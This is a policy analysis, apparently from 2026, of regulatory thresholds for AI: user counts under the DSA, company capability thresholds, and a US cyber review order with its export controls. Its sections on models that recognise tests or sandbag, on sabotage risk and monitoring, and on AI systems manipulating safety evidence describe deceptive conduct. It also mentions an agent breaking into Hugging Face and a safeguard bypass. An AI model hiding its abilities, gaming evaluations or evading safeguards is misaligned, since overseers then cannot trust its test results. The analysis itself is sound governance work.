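The Commission began its assessment in October 2025, when OpenAI reported about 120 million users (Euronews, 2025). It hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, but designated ChatGPT only on 31 August. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so as of early December the additional duties have not taken effect. That deadline falls about 15 months after OpenAI published its user figure, whereas the AI Act's compute threshold takes effect at once.

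ChatGPT had far more than 45 million users, but the DSA's top tier covers only platforms and search engines. The delay arose mostly because the Commission had to decide whether a chatbot was either. It classified ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web. The Commission could decide faster on the next chatbot that searches the web, but one that never does might still fall outside the top tier, however many users it had.

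Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers information retrieval but not conversation, and adds that the platform label would have given OpenAI a liability shield. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, find that the decision does not appear to separate the two functions. They note that only some of ChatGPT's users use search, but that OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which could include ordinary chat. The Commission has not yet settled the question, which matters for teenagers who confide in ChatGPT because those conversations may involve no web search.

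The duties suit a widely used service. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to minors, mental well-being, elections and fundamental rights, and undergo yearly independent audits. It will also have to publish a record of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. Researchers at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, are already using this right of access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites.

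An AI feature can come under the DSA without reaching 45 million users of its own if a company builds it into a service that is already designated, as Google did with its summaries. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, xAI's chatbot, as part of its supervision of X.

### One model, three ways to reach it

Counting gets harder when a model is available outside its developer's own app. Consider a hypothetical open-weight model with the following EU figures for one month:

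- Its developer's app has 20 million registered users and 4 million visitors who do not log in.
- Through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model, it has 12,000 business customers. One of them runs a travel app in which 25 million people use the model.
- People have downloaded it 2 million times, and other companies that host their own copies serve 15 million people.

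| Rule | What it would count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XIII, business users | 12,000 API customers | Above 10,000, so high impact presumed |
| Annex XIII, end-users | At least the 20 million registered app users | No threshold set |
| Digital Services Act | At most 24 million users of the developer's app | Below 45 million |
| Röttger and colleagues' proposal | Up to 64 million users across all three routes | Above a threshold of a few million |

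The API count is the most misleading, since just one of the 12,000 customers, a travel app, has 25 million users. Röttger and colleagues address this by having the travel app report its own users. But the same person may use the developer's app, the travel app and a copy hosted elsewhere. The true number of people could be as low as 25 million, if everyone who uses the model elsewhere also uses the travel app, or as high as 64 million, if nobody uses more than one of these services. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect. That is probably right for a threshold of 5 million, but double counting could determine whether the model crosses a threshold of 45 million. To remove the overlap, companies would have to match their users' identities, which would reduce privacy somewhat.

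The download figure is almost useless for counting users, because one copy may serve a single hobbyist or millions of customers, and the total doesn't show how many people are in the EU or still use the model. Its developer could unknowingly pass a user threshold because of what other companies did with their copies, and couldn't withdraw those copies. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose collecting figures from the hosts. They ignore people who run a model only for themselves, because there are too few to affect a count in the millions. That is sensible for political bias, but an attacker might prefer a private copy because its use is hidden.

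More detailed counting rules are possible. The Digital Markets Act limits the market power of the largest technology companies. Its annex, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Annex*, specifies how to identify active end users and business users for each type of service the law lists. Even for these, companies have to come to "the best approximation possible". The list does not include generative AI.

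### Different triggers for different duties

A law can use different triggers for different duties. Ball's draft federal law uses its spending threshold only for safety frameworks on catastrophic risk. A separate threshold of 25 million monthly US users, averaged over 12 months, applies to developers whose products minors might foreseeably use. Developers who meet it would have to publish how their models are meant to behave, which instructions take priority and how they protect minors. Developers of language models designed primarily for children would have this duty regardless of how many users they had. There is no clear evidence that anyone has introduced the draft in Congress.

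The draft counts only people who start at least one logged-in session or API call, whereas the DSA also counts visitors who never log in. A company close to 25 million users could therefore lower its count by letting people chat without an account, which would also make it harder to tell which of them were children. The draft would let the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, write more detailed counting rules.

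The division of duties is sound, mainly because a developer learns how many users a model has only months after release. The developer can still correct a chatbot's political bias or improve its protections for children at that point, but it cannot recall stolen parameters or instructions for a weapon, so duties to prevent those harms must apply earlier.

A trigger based on user numbers can also cover companies that the other triggers miss. A start-up might fine-tune someone else's open-weight model into a companion chatbot that 30 million Americans use. If it spent little on research, earned less than $500 million a year and trained no model with close to 10^26 FLOP, it would have no duties under California's law or the FRONTIER Act, but Ball's draft would require it to publish how the chatbot is supposed to respond to teenage users.

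## Capability thresholds set and tested by AI companies

Training compute, revenue and user numbers are indirect evidence that a model might be dangerous. Capability thresholds are more direct because they depend on what the model can do in tests. Most practical experience with them comes from AI companies, which write them into their own safety policies. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, and legislators in California, New York and the EU have built on them.

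### From a feared harm to a safeguard

To set a capability threshold, a company starts with a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and asks what currently prevents it. If the main obstacle is that few people have the skills, the company sets its threshold at a model that could supply those skills. It then links the threshold to safeguards and runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help cause severe harm. These tests range from multiple-choice questions about laboratory work to trials in which volunteers plan an attack with and without the model's help.

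Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, has four thresholds.

| Feared harm | Capability threshold | Anthropic's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons of known kinds | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for finding flaws, protection against theft |
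| New weapons as destructive as COVID-19 or worse | With the model, a well-funded team no longer needs one of a few hundred leading specialists | The same protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to governments on early detection |
| Sabotage by an AI system | The system has enough access, autonomy and skill at deception that catastrophic sabotage is plausible | Public reports on the system's abilities, its behaviour and how Anthropic monitors it |
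| Runaway progress in AI research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, outside review |

Only the research threshold has a numerical test, which is doubling the pace of progress so that two years' worth happens in one. If more compute and better methods together normally improve AI as much as a ninefold increase in compute each year, a year at double pace would equal an 81-fold increase. For the other thresholds, someone has to judge what counts as "significantly" helping or as plausible sabotage. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That is workable in a company policy but difficult in a statute, because a developer facing fines needs to know which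 test results create legal duties.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow the same steps of identifying a harm, setting a capability threshold, testing models against it and requiring safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets two levels, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats, and Critical if it helps experts create dangerous new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one. The revision stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, whereas Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Google DeepMind also tests models against lower "alert thresholds", which are meant to give the company time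 to prepare before a model becomes dangerous.

### From commitments to plans

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) then announced a rewritten policy that separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to do the latter alone, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. In exchange, it promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a detailed report on its models' risks every three to six months.

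OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws, criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. GovAI concluded that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep.

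This is a good argument for putting thresholds into law. A statute applies to all competitors, so no company has to choose between its safeguards and its market position. Anthropic itself would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough.

The policies also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can correct a flawed threshold within weeks, whereas amending a statute can take years. But the company can also change a threshold just as its models approach it, and outsiders have trouble telling whether it did so to fix a flaw or to suit itself.

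### Claude Opus 4 and a danger Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force that month, Anthropic could deploy a model with its ordinary safeguards, called ASL-2, if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic could deploy it only with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, and only after a further assessment confirmed that it did not need even stricter ones.

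The relevant threshold was the first in the table, significant help to people with basic technical training. In one trial, participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. The improvement in planning was large, but the trial did not show whether the participants could have carried out their plans in a laboratory.

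Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that it had. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. It added filters that block dangerous biological and chemical requests and tightened security against theft of the model's parameters. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, kept the ordinary safeguards.

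The trigger was therefore Anthropic's own uncertainty. This is a sensible way to treat a risk of mass death, since proof might come only from an attack, but it would be harder to write into law. Anthropic chose to treat an ambiguous result as a warning. A less cautious company could have declared the model sufficiently far from the threshold based on the same trial, and a regulator that disagreed would have had to argue about how much uncertainty is too much.

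A threshold also achieves little if the safeguards it triggers do not work. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in its filters and raised its earlier assessment of this risk.

### Cyber capability in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI made a similar decision about hacking. Under its framework, a model rates High in cybersecurity if the model removes the obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, could do this, but treated the model as High and applied the corresponding safeguards because it could not rule out the possibility.

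In the spring, Anthropic held back Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, from general release, even though the company's policy has no cyber threshold. This was one of the most important restrictions a company has placed on its own model, and, according to Mowshowitz, Amodei has since listed the delay among the decisions that cost Anthropic most commercially. Companies can voluntarily respond to a danger nobody wrote down in advance, but a government can't rely on them to do so, and US officials later turned to cyber tests of their own.

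### What a test of 40 tasks can settle

Suppose a company sets its cyber threshold at solving half of all tasks of a certain kind, and tests a model on 40 of them. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks tested. If the model solves 20 tasks, the margin is about 15 percentage points, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Any result from 14 to 26 tasks is compatible with a true rate of exactly 50%, so the test gives a clear answer only for models well above or below the threshold.

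Near the threshold, the burden of proof therefore matters more than the score. A model with a true success rate of 60% exceeds the threshold, but it would solve the 27 tasks needed to prove this only about one time in five. If duties applied only after such proof, they would usually not apply to this model. If the company instead had to rule the capability out, it would fail to do so about four times in five for a model with a true rate of 40%, and would apply safeguards the model did not need. Anthropic's 2025 policy took the second approach.

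Using 96 tasks would reduce the margin of error to 10 points, and using 384 would reduce it to 5, but experts have to write and check each task, and a task is no longer useful if its answer leaks into training data. Running the same 40 tasks many times removes the random variation between attempts, but not the variation that comes from which 40 tasks the company chose.

Other measures of ability have the same problem. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a human when the model can complete it half the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible error in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 8 hours might really be 3.5 or 18. The estimated doubling time for horizons changed by less than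 10% in every version of the analysis. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident about how fast models are improving but unsure whether a particular model is above a fixed threshold, which is what a trigger has to establish.

### Weak elicitation and saturated tests

The margin of error covers only chance, but a test can also be biased. The most common cause is weak elicitation, which means testers don't draw out the model's best performance. If a model finds a working attack on 10% of its attempts, a test that allows one attempt gives a low score, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts succeeds at least once about 65% of the time. Refusals can also hide ability. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will fail a biology test it could otherwise pass, but someone who steals or downloads the model can train the refusals away. Serious testers therefore use a version without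 refusals, give it good software tools and let it try many times.

A capability test measures only what a model can do with the techniques known at the time. Reasoning training made o1 far better than GPT-4o at science and mathematics, probably from the same base model. A developer that had cleared the base model a year earlier would have had to test again. Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities, also takes money and skilled staff. A company that would rather not find a dangerous ability can put less effort into it, which is much harder to prove than a false compute figure.

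Capability tests also become outdated. When models solve nearly every task, a test is "saturated" and can no longer distinguish an able model from a dangerous one. A low score on an easy test is good evidence of safety, but a perfect score may show only that the test was easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability are now saturated, and that it is less confident in rating the risk as low. Better methods make compute thresholds less useful by producing capable models with less compute, and they also make capability tests less useful unless someone keeps writing harder tasks.

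As the tests become less informative, companies rely more on judgement. For its February 2026 report, Anthropic surveyed its staff about how they used its models for research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are known to be poor at such estimates. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

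### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may act more carefully than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Adding more tasks does not reduce either problem, because a model that recognises the existing tasks as tests will probably recognise the new ones too.

The reliability of test results matters most for the sabotage threshold, which depends on how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly over whether the model's awareness of being tested could weaken the evidence that it was safe. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that outsiders can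 hardly tell whether a good score reflects a safe model or one that learned in training to do well on that kind of test.

So far, the problem is less serious for biological and cyber thresholds. Testers can train a model directly on the dangerous task, which makes it harder for the model to hide its ability. They can also watch what people achieve with the model's help. But Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the analysis behind its safety assessments, and recommends that developers then consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

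### Companies that grade themselves

In every framework described here, the company writes the threshold, chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what the results mean. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve it only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

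Anthropic has gone further than most in asking outsiders to check its work. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the sabotage part of the August report. Anthropic had raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low". The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

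Those reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have removed any passage or blocked publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a regulator could not let a company decide whether unfavourable findings are published.

In early November METR published a second assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, this time with much more access. By then it was uncertain whether the speed-up had reached the doubling threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated publicly in August that the speed-up was still less than double. In the private version of its report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential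 RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's overall estimate, which was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

That range doesn't show whether the threshold of 2 was crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from July's models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public can't easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

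Anthropic's policy guarantees a full outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so if it wrongly concludes that a model has not, the policy doesn't guarantee a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases, and Anthropic has so far invited reviews voluntarily.

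*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits with access to non-public information, such as training processes and staff interviews. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and their findings would lapse when the models changed. The proposal has four levels of assurance, and at the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. A legal capability threshold introduced now would therefore depend on considerable trust in the developers it covers.

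### Thresholds for intolerable risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and governments made a similar promise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends that companies, governments, academics and civil society agree on these thresholds together. It argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety while the evidence is poor.

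Their recommendation to include a margin of safety partly solves the statistical problem. If danger begins when a model can solve half the tasks, the trigger on a 40-task test could be set at 14 tasks, or 35%. A model that had just reached the dangerous level would score below that only about 2% of the time. A lower trigger also causes more false alarms, so a margin like this works better for a duty to investigate than for a ban on release.

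Raman and colleagues also stress the choice of baseline. If a company compares each new model with the tools already available, each step may look small even though the steps add up to a large change. Anthropic avoids this in its threshold for new weapons by comparing its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A law would need a similar fixed date, because otherwise developers could clear each new model by comparing it with the previous one.

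Besides weapons and hacking, the Berkeley proposal covers discrimination, manipulation and economic disruption, which it argues industry frameworks neglect. That criticism is fair, but these harms depend mostly on how many people use a model and for what, so testing the model alone reveals little about them. Even for weapons, capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well its safeguards hold. Some researchers would therefore set thresholds directly in terms of likelihood and severity. Raman and colleagues caution that such estimates may give only a very broad range for events that have never happened.

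### Who pays to find out

Under a law based purely on capability, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by testing it. However good the tests are, the law has to require them for every model, including the thousands that are obviously harmless. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argues that this would ruin many start-ups and entrench the largest companies.

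At the estimated 2026 price of compute, a 10^24 FLOP training run costs about $320,000. If a full set of evaluations cost $200,000, it would add over 60% to the cost of that run, but less than 1% to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run. Testing 1,000 new models would cost $200 million, compared with $6 million for the roughly 30 models that Epoch AI projects will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 in its middle scenario.

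Transformer proposes two stages instead. A compute threshold selects the models that developers must test, and only the test results can lead to restrictions. This is close to the role that Heim and Koessler gave to compute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends this use of compute by distinguishing rules about process, such as registering a model, from rules about what a developer may do with it. If compute wrongly selects a harmless model for a process rule, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork. A ban needs better evidence, but until governments can run high-quality evaluations themselves, compute and cost may be the only workable measures.

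However, a model that the first stage misses never reaches the second. The two-stage design therefore suits the first appearance of a new danger, which will probably come from one of the largest training runs. It works much less well when that danger spreads to distilled and more efficient models, a problem the Transformer essay deliberately sets aside. To close this gap, some versions of SB 1047 also covered models with abilities similar to those above the compute threshold. The essay calls this "a bit of a fudge", since someone has to test a small model to know that it qualifies. Giving mid-sized models a short automated test, and fully evaluating only those that score high, would catch some of these cases and cost much less than testing everything.

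### Company thresholds inside the law

California's SB 53 already has a version of the two-stage design, but it lets companies set the capability thresholds in the second stage. Developers that meet its compute and revenue triggers must publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they assess them. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

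Developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, so they have a reason to promise little. Anthropic handles the requirements of SB 53 in a document separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, partly because the law defines catastrophic risk differently. Calvin criticised this compliance framework as weaker than the voluntary policy and said it contains nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the framework as a matter of flexibility. If Calvin is right, the state can't enforce Anthropic's more demanding promises.

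The FRONTIER Act would follow the same order, first determining which developers must write a framework based on compute, revenue and spending. Under both laws, a company's own findings cannot bring a smaller model into scope. For example, neither law would require a developer's framework to cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the developer's tests showed that the model could help a novice build a biological weapon.

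The federal bill does more to check the quality of the thresholds, but only at the very largest developers. A government-licensed organisation would judge whether those developers' safety measures are adequate. Other large developers could set their thresholds too high and still pass their annual audit.

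## The US government's cyber benchmark and export order of 2026

In June 2026 the US government adopted a capability threshold that companies neither set nor test themselves. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June, a model qualifies for a voluntary government review if its hacking ability reaches a classified threshold on a classified test. Ten days later, without any published test, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them worldwide for almost three weeks.

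### The order of 2 June

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. An earlier draft would reportedly have asked developers to share such models with the government for up to 90 days before release. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the administration withdrew that draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. The signed version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cut the period to 30 days.

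It directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for this decision while still working on the model. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Early access is supposed to help the partners strengthen critical infrastructure.

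The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer. The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The companies' own policies, however, treat biological weapons as a central danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a shift from the focus on AI safety in President Biden's order towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

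The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities". WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, expects the definition to emerge from the classified process. Officials will share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for answering a developer who asks whether a model is covered. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations called the definition of a covered model both the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. A critic interviewed by PBS thought leaving so much to the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

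The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model, so a developer that refuses to take part breaks no rule. But WSGR Data Advisor points out that this clause does not mention export controls, and a model designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for them. A developer that volunteers for the test may therefore supply the evidence for a compulsory restriction. This gives developers a good reason not to volunteer, which weakens a trigger that depends on their participation.

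### The withheld framework

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary review. On 3 August the White House said they had finished on time, but would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Officials went through the framework with selected companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

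Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported leaked details of the framework, which covers closed models, whose parameters the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on which employees can. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, and sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out.

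A review just before release comes too late to address some dangers. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was still being tested, and a framework that applies only once a model is nearly finished would probably not have covered it in time.

The framework also excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Developers can't withdraw these models, which include many of the leading Chinese ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework was never going to be the right tool for the Chinese models because it relies on cooperation before release. The administration had considered other measures, including trade restrictions and an official warning against using Chinese models.

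The Next Web reported in August that the benchmark and the threshold were classified but the framework was not. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of these records, which includes the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government now argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security. Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They date from June to September, so officials were approving partners both before and after they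 finished the framework.

The refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of early December, the text still appears to be secret, and no court seems to have ruled on whether the government may withhold it. It is also unclear which models the NSA director has designated.

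### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead started with a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it shared with the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the risk consultancy Stratfor, describes the request as pressure and adds that federal officials vetted the partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and promised to work with officials on a general release. The administration approved the release on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day (Fortune, 2026).

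The delay lasted 13 days, within the 30 the order allows. But the agencies had not yet completed the framework, and nobody has disclosed whether GPT-5.6 passed a threshold or what officials learned from the delay. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) concluded from the episode that the review had no defined starting point, no stated grounds for extending it and no rule for what happens when time runs out. She proposes a maximum period after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

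### Secret tasks and a secret line

There are good reasons to keep the test secret. A company can't train its model to fail tasks it has never seen, and secret tasks are less likely to leak into training data. A realistic hacking test might also contain unpatched software flaws, which would help attackers if published.

These reasons are much weaker for the threshold. De Mooy points to encryption, where American export rules have for decades stated the key length at which controls apply, while the government kept its own assessment methods classified. The NSA could similarly announce that it will designate any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help, but keep the test networks secret. A developer might then try to keep its model just below the threshold, but it would have to do so without seeing the tasks.

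Some companies can also infer the secret threshold more easily than others. Suppose a company has submitted three models that scored 40%, 55% and 70% on its own hacking tests, and the NSA designated only the last. The company can roughly place the threshold between 55% and 70%, and each further decision narrows the range. A start-up submitting its first model has no such information. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, similarly notes that only the big companies have read the framework's rules, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from left and right wants the government to publish the framework.

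The drawbacks are greatest when someone disputes a designation. A developer cannot easily argue that its model falls below a threshold it has never seen, or show that the NSA treated a competitor more leniently. The executive order gives companies no enforceable rights, so a developer would have to sue under some other law. Allied governments have even less information. An essay in Tech Policy Press expresses doubt that many of them will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their own use, and the August reports left open whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

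Other parts of the government may also be releasing less evidence to the public. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests new models under agreements with their developers. De Mooy notes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

A classified benchmark could stay accurate longer than a number in a statute, because the NSA can add harder tasks as soon as models master the old ones and can move the threshold without waiting for Congress or a public consultation. But outsiders can't tell whether the agency is doing so. If it left the threshold unchanged for two years, more and more ordinary models would be covered as hacking skills spread, and outsiders couldn't tell whether this was because danger had risen or because the threshold was outdated.

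### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to do security work that they normally block. The researchers' report reached the government.

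| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide, while Mythos 5 remains limited to approved organisations |

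The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The order did not apply to American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

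Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, before the models returned, the company trained an additional filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also leads to more refusals of harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and faster warnings about serious bypasses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls lists further commitments, such as reporting malicious activity and coordinating with the government on future models. Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). This explanation gives other developers little idea of what they would have to do in the same position.

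### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government did not publish its evidence. Its case comes mainly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, whose account Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said the bypass was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. He said the government imposed export controls reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed White House official told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate.

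Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, previously known flaws. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also obtained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could produce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. R Street, a free-market think tank, asked why the government had put no controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 if it had the same abilities.

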